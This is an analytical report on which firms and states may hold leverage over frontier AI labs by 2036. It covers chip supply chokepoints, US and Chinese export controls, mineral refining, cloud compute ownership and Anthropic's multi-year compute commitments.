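# Who will hold leverage over frontier AI in 2036

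## What leverage over frontier AI means and who could have it

Leverage over frontier AI is the ability to change what the most advanced AI systems are or how people use them, even against the wishes of the companies that build them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The few private companies that build these models, known as labs, rely on other organizations for chips, electricity, money and legal permission to sell. Each dependency could give someone outside the lab a say in what it does. It is unclear who will still have such a say in 2036, because a company or a government can spend ten years getting rid of a dependency.

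Governments start from a weaker position with AI than they had with nuclear physics, spaceflight or the internet, where public money drove the research. The US government spent roughly 3.3 billion dollars on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025, while private US investment in AI was more than 109 billion dollars in 2024, according to Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*. Segal finds no settled balance between the firms and the state.

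### How a frontier model comes to exist

Frontier models need compute, the processing power used to train and run them. Compute comes mainly from specialized chips that firms such as Nvidia design and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces. Labs and cloud companies install these chips in data centers, large buildings that use a lot of electricity. A chip company can refuse to sell its chips, a government can ban their export, a utility can refuse to connect a data center, and a cloud company can refuse to rent out the chips it has installed.

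The next step is training. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, developers first collect and filter an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, software adjusts the model's weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they set the strengths of the connections inside it. Post-training refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers.

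Companies use most of their research compute before the final training run that produces the finished model, on experiments at various scales, on generating artificial training data and on models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). So a rule that applies only to the final run misses most of the work, while a cloud company that rents them the chips could in principle interrupt all of it.

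Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model. The lab may keep the model for its own staff, in which case outsiders know little about what it does. The lab may instead sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model on servers the lab owns or rents. Or it may publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run it. With an API, the lab can watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a customer, but nobody can recall published weights.

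How soon a refusal takes effect matters a great deal. If a supplier stops shipping chips, existing models keep running and installed chips keep training new ones, so the refusal takes effect later, when the lack of new chips prevents models from being built. If a lab closes an API account, the customer loses access to the model the same day, but the lab still has the weights and can use them.

### What counts as leverage

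The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, similarly define power as the ability to induce a government or firm to do something it would otherwise not want to do. They separate this from market power, the ability to charge more than a product costs to make. Leverage over frontier AI is a little wider than their definition, because some acts need nobody's compliance. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights changes which models people around the world can run, without having to persuade any rivals.

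Wealth helps, but it is not the same as leverage. An investor with billions in a lab but no votes can do little until the lab needs more money. The best measurements of how dependence turns into power come from trade between countries. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, modeled eighty economies, cut the trade between every possible pair and compared what each side lost. In the median pair, one country's loss was more than four times the other's. Size mattered, since the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. How much of a country's production relied on trade it could not replace also mattered, while the balance of trade between the two countries explained almost nothing. The simulations hold prices fixed, and a lab and its cloud provider differ from two countries, so the reasoning applies to AI better than the fourfold ratio does.

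Fame does not give a person the power to stop anything, and formal authority may not either. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as a practical ability that specific, nameable people or organizations hold. They must be able to notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision behind it, and stop or limit what is happening before it is too late to matter. They must also be accountable for failing to use that ability. Warning, auditing and recommending a halt do not count as control. If a system changes faster than its overseers can understand it and act, they may keep their legal powers but lose practical control.

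The same paper distinguishes three abilities that people often conflate: building, checking and stopping. In frontier AI, different actors hold them. Companies build the models and make the decisions. Independent evaluators can find a dangerous ability in a model and warn about it, but they cannot stop its release. Investors put a price on risk, or more often on speed, and governments can regulate only inside their own borders. No structure connects these actors. By this standard, most actors with leverage over frontier AI do not control it. A chip supplier, for example, can halt deliveries without knowing what a customer is training.

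### Veto and steering

Much of the leverage over AI is veto power, which can stop something but cannot decide what happens instead. One historical example from Rosenbacke and colleagues is the tribunes of ancient Rome, officials who could forbid an act of government but could not run the government themselves. Similarly, a company that refuses to sell chips to a lab does not make the lab train a safer model. The lab may train a smaller one or buy chips from another supplier.

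A veto holder can steer a lab by offering to lift the veto on certain conditions. For example, a cloud company might agree to keep renting compute to a lab if the lab lets outsiders test its next model. This works only to the extent that the cloud company can tell whether the tests were serious, which takes expertise it may not have. A veto holder who can't judge the alternatives can still refuse, but has trouble getting specific concessions in return.

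Each lab can stop its own work but not its rivals', so a veto over one lab is a veto over the frontier only if that lab is far ahead or its rivals depend on the same supplier.

### Four questions to ask of any lever

Levers over AI are as different as a shipment, a share vote, a court order and a download, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each.

1. What can its holder stop or change? This covers the veto and steering distinction, the number of labs within reach, and the stage of the work that the lever touches.
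2. How fast does it work? Closing an account takes minutes. A statute can take years, and by then the model that prompted it may be obsolete.
3. What does using it cost the holder? A seller that cuts off a customer loses the sale. An official who blocks a release loses no revenue, but may face a lawsuit, angry legislators or an industry that moves abroad.
4. How long does the target need to find a way around? The way around might be another supplier, another country, a more efficient method or a copy of somebody else's weights.

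The last of these matters most for a forecast about 2036. If a target needs three years to escape a lever and starts now, the lever is powerful today but may be useless in ten years.

### A simple bargaining rule

As a rule of thumb, a threat is credible when carrying it out would hurt the holder less than giving in would hurt the target, and it lasts only until the target has a substitute.

In a hypothetical example of leverage, a cloud company supplies most of a lab's compute and demands the exclusive right to resell the lab's next model. Agreeing would cost the lab $5 billion in sales through other channels, and the right is worth about as much to the cloud company. If the cloud company cuts the lab off, the lab loses $1 billion a month for the ten months it takes to find other compute, or $10 billion in all. The cloud company loses $2 billion in rent before it finds new tenants.

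The lab gives in because the demand would cost it 5 billion and eviction would cost it 10 billion. The cloud company would carry out the threat because eviction would cost it 2 billion, less than the 5 billion at stake. Clayton and colleagues call the lab's half of this the participation constraint, meaning that a target accepts a demand only if refusing would leave it worse off. The cloud company can therefore demand up to 10 billion in this example. But nobody would believe a threat to evict the lab over 1 billion, because eviction would cost the cloud company twice that.

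Changing one number in this example can be enough for the lab to refuse. If the lab has arranged for a second supplier that can take over in three months, being cut off costs it only $3 billion, so it refuses. The threat stops working once the lab can replace the compute in under five months. Owning part of a customer can also weaken a supplier's leverage. If the lab still needs ten months, but the cloud company owns shares in the lab that would lose $4 billion of value in a cutoff, carrying out the threat costs the cloud company $6 billion. That is more than the $5 billion at stake, so the lab can refuse without expecting to be cut off.

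The first half of the rule is a simplification, and it fails in a case that matters for safety. The holder actually compares the cost of acting with what the concession is worth to the holder. That value matches the target's cost only when the demand moves something valuable from one side to the other, as the resale right does. Suppose the cloud company asks the lab to delay a risky model for six months. The delay may cost the lab the same 5 billion dollars but be worth only 1 billion to the cloud company. The threat is then empty, because acting on it would cost the cloud company 2 billion, even though the lab's costs haven't changed. Far fewer firms would pay that much to make a lab more careful than could pressure one for money.

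A holder can strengthen a weak threat by combining it with others. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* that a dominant state's power comes from its ability to coordinate threats across unrelated dealings, such as access to dollar payments and to semiconductors. In the invented case, a government that could deny the lab compute for three months (a loss of 3 billion) and also cancel contracts worth another 3 billion would threaten a total loss of 6 billion, and the lab would give in again.

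Substitutes weaken the threat of a cutoff. After a cutoff, the target looks for other suppliers or buyers. Sanctions on Russian oil and gas did less damage than they might have because China and India kept buying. A target that expects a cutoff also starts preparing before it happens. In the 2025 paper, Clayton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the machines that print advanced chips, which the Dutch company ASML makes. They argue that withholding these machines from China is powerful only to the extent that China cannot buy or build a close substitute. Each use of such leverage also gives every other buyer a reason to look for an alternative.

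The rule assumes that both sides know the numbers, which they seldom do, and it treats each dispute as the only one. A supplier with twenty customers may carry out a threat against one at a loss so that the other nineteen take its threats seriously. Public officials do not weigh profits, so for them "cost" has to mean political damage and legal risk.

### Who the candidates are

Labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide what to train and know more about their models than anyone outside. Chip suppliers can withhold hardware, and some of them control a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that has only one or a few suppliers and that buyers cannot quickly go around. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the danger lies almost entirely in losing the input, rather than in paying more for it. Cloud companies, above all the hyperscalers that run very large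 data centers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), rent out compute and often sell the labs' models as well. Investors decide whether a lab can afford its next model, while founders with supervoting shares, which carry many votes each, can keep control with a small stake. National security agencies can use export controls, the rules on which goods, software or know-how may go abroad, and can choose which labs the government buys from. Courts and legislatures can forbid a practice or make it expensive. Publishers of open-weight models, such as China's DeepSeek, and the people who download them can make an ability impossible for anyone to withdraw.

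Maps of who supplies whom capture only part of the leverage over frontier AI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted relationships between organizations from over 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most connections, though the search started from 36 model developers and covers the organizations around them best. The paper also ranks organizations by how far upstream they are, meaning how much others depend on their supplies. TSMC comes first, and US federal agencies and the US military come close to last. The ranking counts only supplies, so the government appears in it as a customer, and export bans and court orders don't affect the score.

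Most governments cannot give such orders. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and almost every other state reaches frontier models through APIs and cloud services. Segal adds that the firms could cut weaker states off from compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. This gives the firms leverage over those states, which would need a frontier model of their own or one with published weights as a substitute.

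## Chips, chipmaking machines and the states that host them

Whether an AI lab rents or buys its chips, it depends on a supply chain in which several steps are each done at scale by only one firm or one country. Governments can give orders to companies on their own soil, so a supplier's location determines which state can stop its deliveries.

### From refined minerals to a finished chip

Chipmaking starts with refined materials. China makes 87 percent of the world's silicon metal, the raw material of most chips, and 99 percent of its primary gallium, a metal used in power and optical components. It also processes 90 percent of rare earths, the metals used in the strongest magnets. Five firms make 90 percent of silicon wafers, the thin discs on which factories build chips. Akimitsu compiled these shares, and those for the later steps, as of July 2026.

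Nvidia, an American company, owns no chip factory and sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto wafers by lithography, which uses light to project a pattern. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Factories in Taiwan produce 92 percent of leading-edge logic chips, which do the calculating.

A logic chip also needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. High-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked right beside the processor, provides that speed. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all of it. The last step, advanced packaging, joins the logic and the memory into one unit, an AI accelerator. TSMC does about 90 percent of this packaging too, and Nvidia sells about 86 percent of the accelerators.

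Under its foreign direct product rule, the American government also claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, extended the claim to more chipmaking equipment in 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*. A Dutch or Taiwanese company may therefore need Washington's permission for a sale to China even if no American takes part.

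### How concentrated each step is

Akimitsu compared concentration across the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which American antitrust agencies use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and four firms with 25 percent each score 4 × 625, or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large firms that would produce the same score, here four. The agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

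In packaging, TSMC's 90 percent share contributes 90 squared, or 8,100, to the index. Akimitsu leaves out small suppliers whose shares the source does not list separately, so the index is a lower bound, but even a single rival holding the other 10 percent would add only 100 points. Dividing 10,000 by 8,100 gives the equivalent of 1.2 equal firms, so buyers of packaging face little more than one firm. For memory, the published index is 4,174, which is what shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent would produce, and is equivalent to 2.4 equal firms.

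| Step | Largest supplier | Home state | Index | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | Chinese refiners, 99% | China | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Rare-earth processing | Chinese refiners, 90% | China | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Chip design software | top three firms, 74% | mainly United States | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML, 100% | Netherlands | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | factories in Taiwan, 92% | Taiwan | share only | – |
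| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | South Korea | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | Taiwan | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, 86% | United States | share only | – |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three firms, 63% | United States | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | top firm, 19% | United States and China | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

The index counts countries for the minerals and firms for the other steps. The bottom row comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, so it is a rough proxy for the whole market.

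Frontier model development is far more concentrated by country than by firm. When Akimitsu counted developers by firm, the index was about 490. By country it was 5,539 in 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. Customers can choose among many developers, but nearly all of them are subject to the US or Chinese government.

Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about monopoly in AI focuses on models, the least concentrated layer. Antitrust law can do little about the other layers. An American merger review has no power over a Chinese refinery and cannot create a second maker of EUV machines. States compete over these layers with export controls and subsidies.

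### Losing an input or paying more for it

A supplier with no rivals can raise its price or refuse to sell. Akimitsu argues that refusal is the real danger with the minerals because they add so little to the cost of a chip. If an input accounts for 1 percent of a product's cost, a 10 percent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about 0.1 percent.

Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and contains $1 worth of gallium. If gallium became ten times as expensive, the chip would cost $10,009. If the factory could get no gallium, it could not make the chip. So a state that controls a cheap input gains little by charging more for it but a great deal from being able to cut it off.

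The argument is weaker for finished accelerators, at the other end of the supply chain, because they are expensive. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so it kept about three quarters of its revenue after the direct cost of its products. Hardware is also the largest lifetime cost of a data center. Buyers therefore pay heavily for Nvidia's market position even when nobody threatens to cut off their supply.

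Akimitsu also warns that a high index does not prove power, since a dominant supplier cannot do much if new firms can enter easily or its buyers are powerful. Nvidia's buyers are powerful. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and several of them design their own chips. Nvidia's supply commitments had meanwhile risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. With so much hardware on order, it would hurt itself badly by refusing to sell to a large customer.

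The index can mislead about the future. Gallium scores almost the same as EUV lithography, but potential competitors have a head start in gallium that nobody outside ASML has in EUV. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all made gallium until cheaper Chinese material drove them out. Western plants still refine about a third of the world's alumina, the ore product that contains gallium, but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing alumina and zinc streams could yield five times current gallium production, and extracting it would require adding equipment to existing plants.

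### American controls on chips and tools

BIS issued its first broad controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China on October 7, 2022, and revised them a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026.

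In January 2026 the US government loosened its controls on one class of chip. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny any license to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has officials decide case by case, provided that the seller accepts several conditions. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, the sales must not delay American customers' orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

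These conditions are a form of steering, but they concern American supply and military use, so a Chinese lab that meets them can train whatever it likes on the chips. Oddly, under the rule a Chinese company could get a case-by-case review for a data center in China but faced a presumption of denial for one anywhere else.

After Washington allowed H200 sales to China, Beijing used its power as the buyer's government to hold them back, and very few chips were delivered. In February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the department had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but nothing had shipped. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributes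 the delay partly to security concerns in Beijing. The first H200s arrived by late August, seven months after the rule, and made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). In November Nvidia forecast $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter, assuming none would come from selling data-center processors to China.

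The government then tightened the rules for Chinese companies outside China. In May, BIS (2026) had reminded exporters that they need a license to supply any firm headquartered in China, wherever it operates. But a Chinese lab could still rent chips in a foreign data center. An interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses these rentals. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

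Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that a seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of total processing performance, an official measure of a chip's computing power. Chips in the H200's class score up to 21,000 each, so about 570 of the strongest would reach the threshold, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

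The same rule requires licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts customers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore build data centers in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The rule also makes it harder for a chip designer without American approval to have its designs made at an advanced factory, since the factory must presume such chips are for data centers unless it can show otherwise.

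The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite export controls, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its share of the cooling and networking draws about 1.5 kilowatts, that is around a million chips. On November 30, shortly before hearings in Congress, Nvidia said it would require the smaller cloud companies that resell its computing power to verify the identity and location of their users, according to Stepansky's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

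### Chinese controls on minerals

China has used its position in refining in a similar way. It required export licenses for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply. China put controls on certain rare earths in April 2025 and greatly expanded them in October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

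After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, China suspended the October controls and the gallium ban for a year. The United States also suspended a September 2025 rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. That suspension runs from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

When the one-year suspension of its rare-earth export controls ended, China extended it by only two months, to January 10, 2027, while the two governments negotiate a broader trade deal (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026). *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes the extension as part of a trade truce that both capitals formalized before an expected meeting of the presidents. China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony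 exports runs until January 27 (Wang, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Its ban on exports to American military users never lapsed (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times, a state newspaper, called the latest extension a sign of goodwill. The extension also maintains the threat, since American buyers have to plan for a possible cutoff every few weeks. That pressure hurts China later by encouraging production elsewhere. Since 2023, companies have announced gallium recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States.

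The truce shows how two states that each hold a chokepoint can restrain each other. An American official who wants to tighten chip controls has to consider what Chinese refiners might stop shipping, and a Chinese official who wants to restrict rare earths has to consider how the United States might tighten chip controls. This mutual threat evidently leaves room for some escalation, since the November rule on rentals came ten days after China extended the rare-earth suspension.

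### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

The American controls have not stopped Chinese labs from building models. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 from Chinese organizations and 68 from American ones. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, though OpenRouter's customers may prefer cheap open models more than other users do. Neither figure measures how good the models are or shows what Chinese labs would have built with unlimited chips.

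The export controls created room for Chinese chipmakers. The Chinese firm Cambricon reported a 4,300 percent jump in revenue in 2025, in the same week that Nvidia reported no sales to China of the H20, the weaker chip it had designed for that market. *Nvidia's China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump* (Paoli, 2025) also reports a warning that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long repeated, that controls push Chinese rivals to innovate. By May 2026 Huang was saying that Nvidia had conceded the Chinese market to Huawei and others (Wccftech, *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*, 2026). Huang is not a neutral source, because he wants to sell chips in China, but Nvidia's sales figures are consistent with his account.

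Chinese labs have also begun moving their software to domestic chips. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Huawei's Ascend chips for both training and use, and that Alibaba says its own chips are in mass production. The report does not establish that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend chips from the start, which would be a greater achievement than adapting it to them.

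Supporters of the controls can argue that Chinese companies would not have obtained a million restricted chips, or rented chips abroad, if domestic chips served them equally well. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the November rule, so closing the rental route seems to have hurt some companies. It expects Chinese labs to train their models at home and run them overseas, which would make Chinese-made chips more important.

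Opponents say every restriction gives Chinese buyers another reason to fund a substitute, and that the United States gives up revenue and influence in return for a delay. China accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's sales before the tighter controls and about 5 percent in recent quarters, according to Blockport. Nvidia's total sales have grown so fast that the loss is barely noticeable, which makes the policy easier for Washington to maintain.

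The Chinese government held up H200 chips after the United States allowed their sale. This is some evidence against the argument, made by opponents of the controls, that sales kept China dependent, but it does not settle the dispute. The Chinese government may have wanted independence all along, in which case the controls sacrificed little American leverage. Or it may have learned from three years of controls not to rely on American permission, a lesson that would outlast any change in the rules. In either case, selling more chips now would probably not restore the old dependence.

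The remaining dispute is whether Chinese factories can make enough good chips without EUV machines and with little foreign memory. If they cannot, the controls limit Chinese compute while those two bottlenecks last.

### What could wear the lever down by 2036

Rival chip designs are the quickest way to avoid depending on Nvidia. Google has used its own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), since 2015, and its engineers designed and deployed the first version in about 15 months. Amazon and Microsoft have their own chips, and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing one with the chip company Broadcom. Labs can also get TPUs through Google's cloud. A lab that can run its models on two kinds of chip depends much less on either seller, though rewriting the software takes skilled people and time.

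If Nvidia's share fell from 86 percent to 50 and three rivals held 25, 15 and 10, the index for accelerators would fall from at least 7,396 to 3,450, the equivalent of about three equal firms. But the index for packaging would not change if TSMC packaged all four firms' chips. A lab that designs its own chip needs the same factories, memory and lithography as Nvidia, and has to compete for some of them with Nvidia, which has $390 billion of commitments. So new designs shift leverage from Nvidia toward TSMC and the memory makers. They do little to reduce the American government's leverage, because most of the new designers are American too.

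Chinese fabrication is a greater threat to the government's leverage but will probably take longer to develop. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, can make fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines by exposing each layer several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. Making more advanced chips economically requires an EUV machine. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chips made with EUV light reached mass production around 2019, about thirteen years later. A Chinese team knows that the method works and can hire people who have worked on it, so it may need less time. China will more likely than not be making chips with its own EUV machines by 2036, but those machines are much less likely to match what ASML is selling by then. Chinese labs could partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if they have enough electricity and memory.

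Moving chip factories out of Taiwan shifts leverage to the countries that host the new ones but leaves it about as strong. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, four and a half years later. At that pace, factories started by 2030 could be running well before 2036. Each one in the United States gives the US government direct legal power over part of the supply and reduces how much Taiwan, or a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, could interrupt. The gain is partial unless packaging moves too, because a logic chip made in Arizona is of little use to an AI lab until it is joined to its memory.

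Lead times for minerals vary the most. According to International Energy Agency figures that Akimitsu reports, opening a new mine takes around ten years or longer after the ore is found, and building one at a known deposit takes four to five. Refineries are a separate obstacle because no private firm wants to build one while a dominant Chinese competitor can undercut it, so Akimitsu suggests that governments guarantee purchases or a minimum price. China's refining lead comes more from investment than from geology. It refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt but has 1.3 percent of the reserves.

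Other countries could break China's hold on gallium sooner than on any other mineral, since the projects already announced need no new mine. Akimitsu expects the least relief in rare-earth processing and tungsten. Magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong, recyclers collect less than 5 percent of old magnets, and tungsten's substitutes only reduce how much a product needs. China's hold on these two could be much weaker in 2036 if governments start paying for refineries now, but most of the new capacity would arrive too late if they wait for the next cutoff.

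## Cloud companies, data centers and electricity

A finished chip is useless until somebody installs it in a data center and powers it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The companies that own the data centers can interrupt the labs' work, and so can the people who decide where to build data centers and whether to connect them to the grid.

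### Who owns the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owns the most, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of its share is its own TPUs. The other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

Using compute is different from owning it. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much compute each leading lab was using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges. DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips among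 DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. DeepMind doesn't rent from an outside company, but it has to share Google's chips with paying customers, including Anthropic.

### What each kind of contract allows

The fastest way for a lab to get more compute is to rent it for a short period. The lab avoids a long commitment to chips it may not need, and the provider can soon raise the price or find another tenant. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill, and told investors that this compute cost significantly more than similar capacity under longer contracts. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

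A lab can instead reserve capacity for many years, promising to spend a minimum amount in return for a lower price and a claim on data centers that may not exist yet. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). For comparison, all the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 drew about 1.9 gigawatts.

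The terms of several such deals became public in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, and in its amendments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts that Anthropic owes the three big cloud companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the terms of Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX, based on SpaceX's filing.

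| Provider | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall; it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, and can drop any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
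| SpaceX (May 2026 deal) | $1.25 billion a month | to May 2029 | either side can leave with 90 days' notice |

SpaceX's deal nominally lasts three years, but the notice period makes it much closer to a short-term rental. Later agreements raised the amount Anthropic may buy from SpaceX to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

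In a newer arrangement, which Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, the lab leases the chips itself and pays other companies to house and run them. Those companies find the land, power and buildings. The lab has more control over its hardware, and no rival AI company runs the servers, but it takes on longer obligations. Some of the power and data center agreements last 20 years, require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the compute, and pass on fuel cost increases without limit, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

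Google, Meta and SpaceX own large data centers outright, so no landlord can evict them. They still need new chips and electricity, and they pay for machines that sit idle.

### How much Anthropic has committed to spend

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion because the October filing listed several overlapping amounts and left the overall total blank.

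As of June 30, 2026, Anthropic owed about $265.6 billion in minimum purchases and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Agreements made after June added about $245 billion. These total about $830 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's categories overlap, so the sum is only a rough guide. The filing also includes an estimate that Anthropic would buy $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU compute for 2028 to 2031, but its table of obligations does not include this amount.

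News organizations counted different parts of Anthropic's compute commitments. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Forlini added the TPU estimate to the same $417 billion and got $542 billion to $567 billion. She dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but it more likely covers deals signed since then, because Global Data Center Hub's figures for that date total only about $105 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. An earlier outside estimate, in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, covers only deals from an eleven-month period.

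Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments, most of them for compute, at $895.4 billion on November 2 and raised the figure to $900.9 billion on November 10. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest spread from 2031 to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

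### Dependence runs both ways

Anthropic's bills are mostly fixed, but its income can vary. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out. Its main suppliers also compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own compute needs first and could learn about its business from the capacity it orders.

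The cloud companies have a lot to lose as well. By Sean's calculation, Amazon's contract with Anthropic accounts for $110 billion, or about 19 percent, of the roughly $578 billion in future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract in September 2026. If Amazon cut Anthropic off in breach of that contract, Anthropic could cancel and stop owing the rest of the $110 billion.

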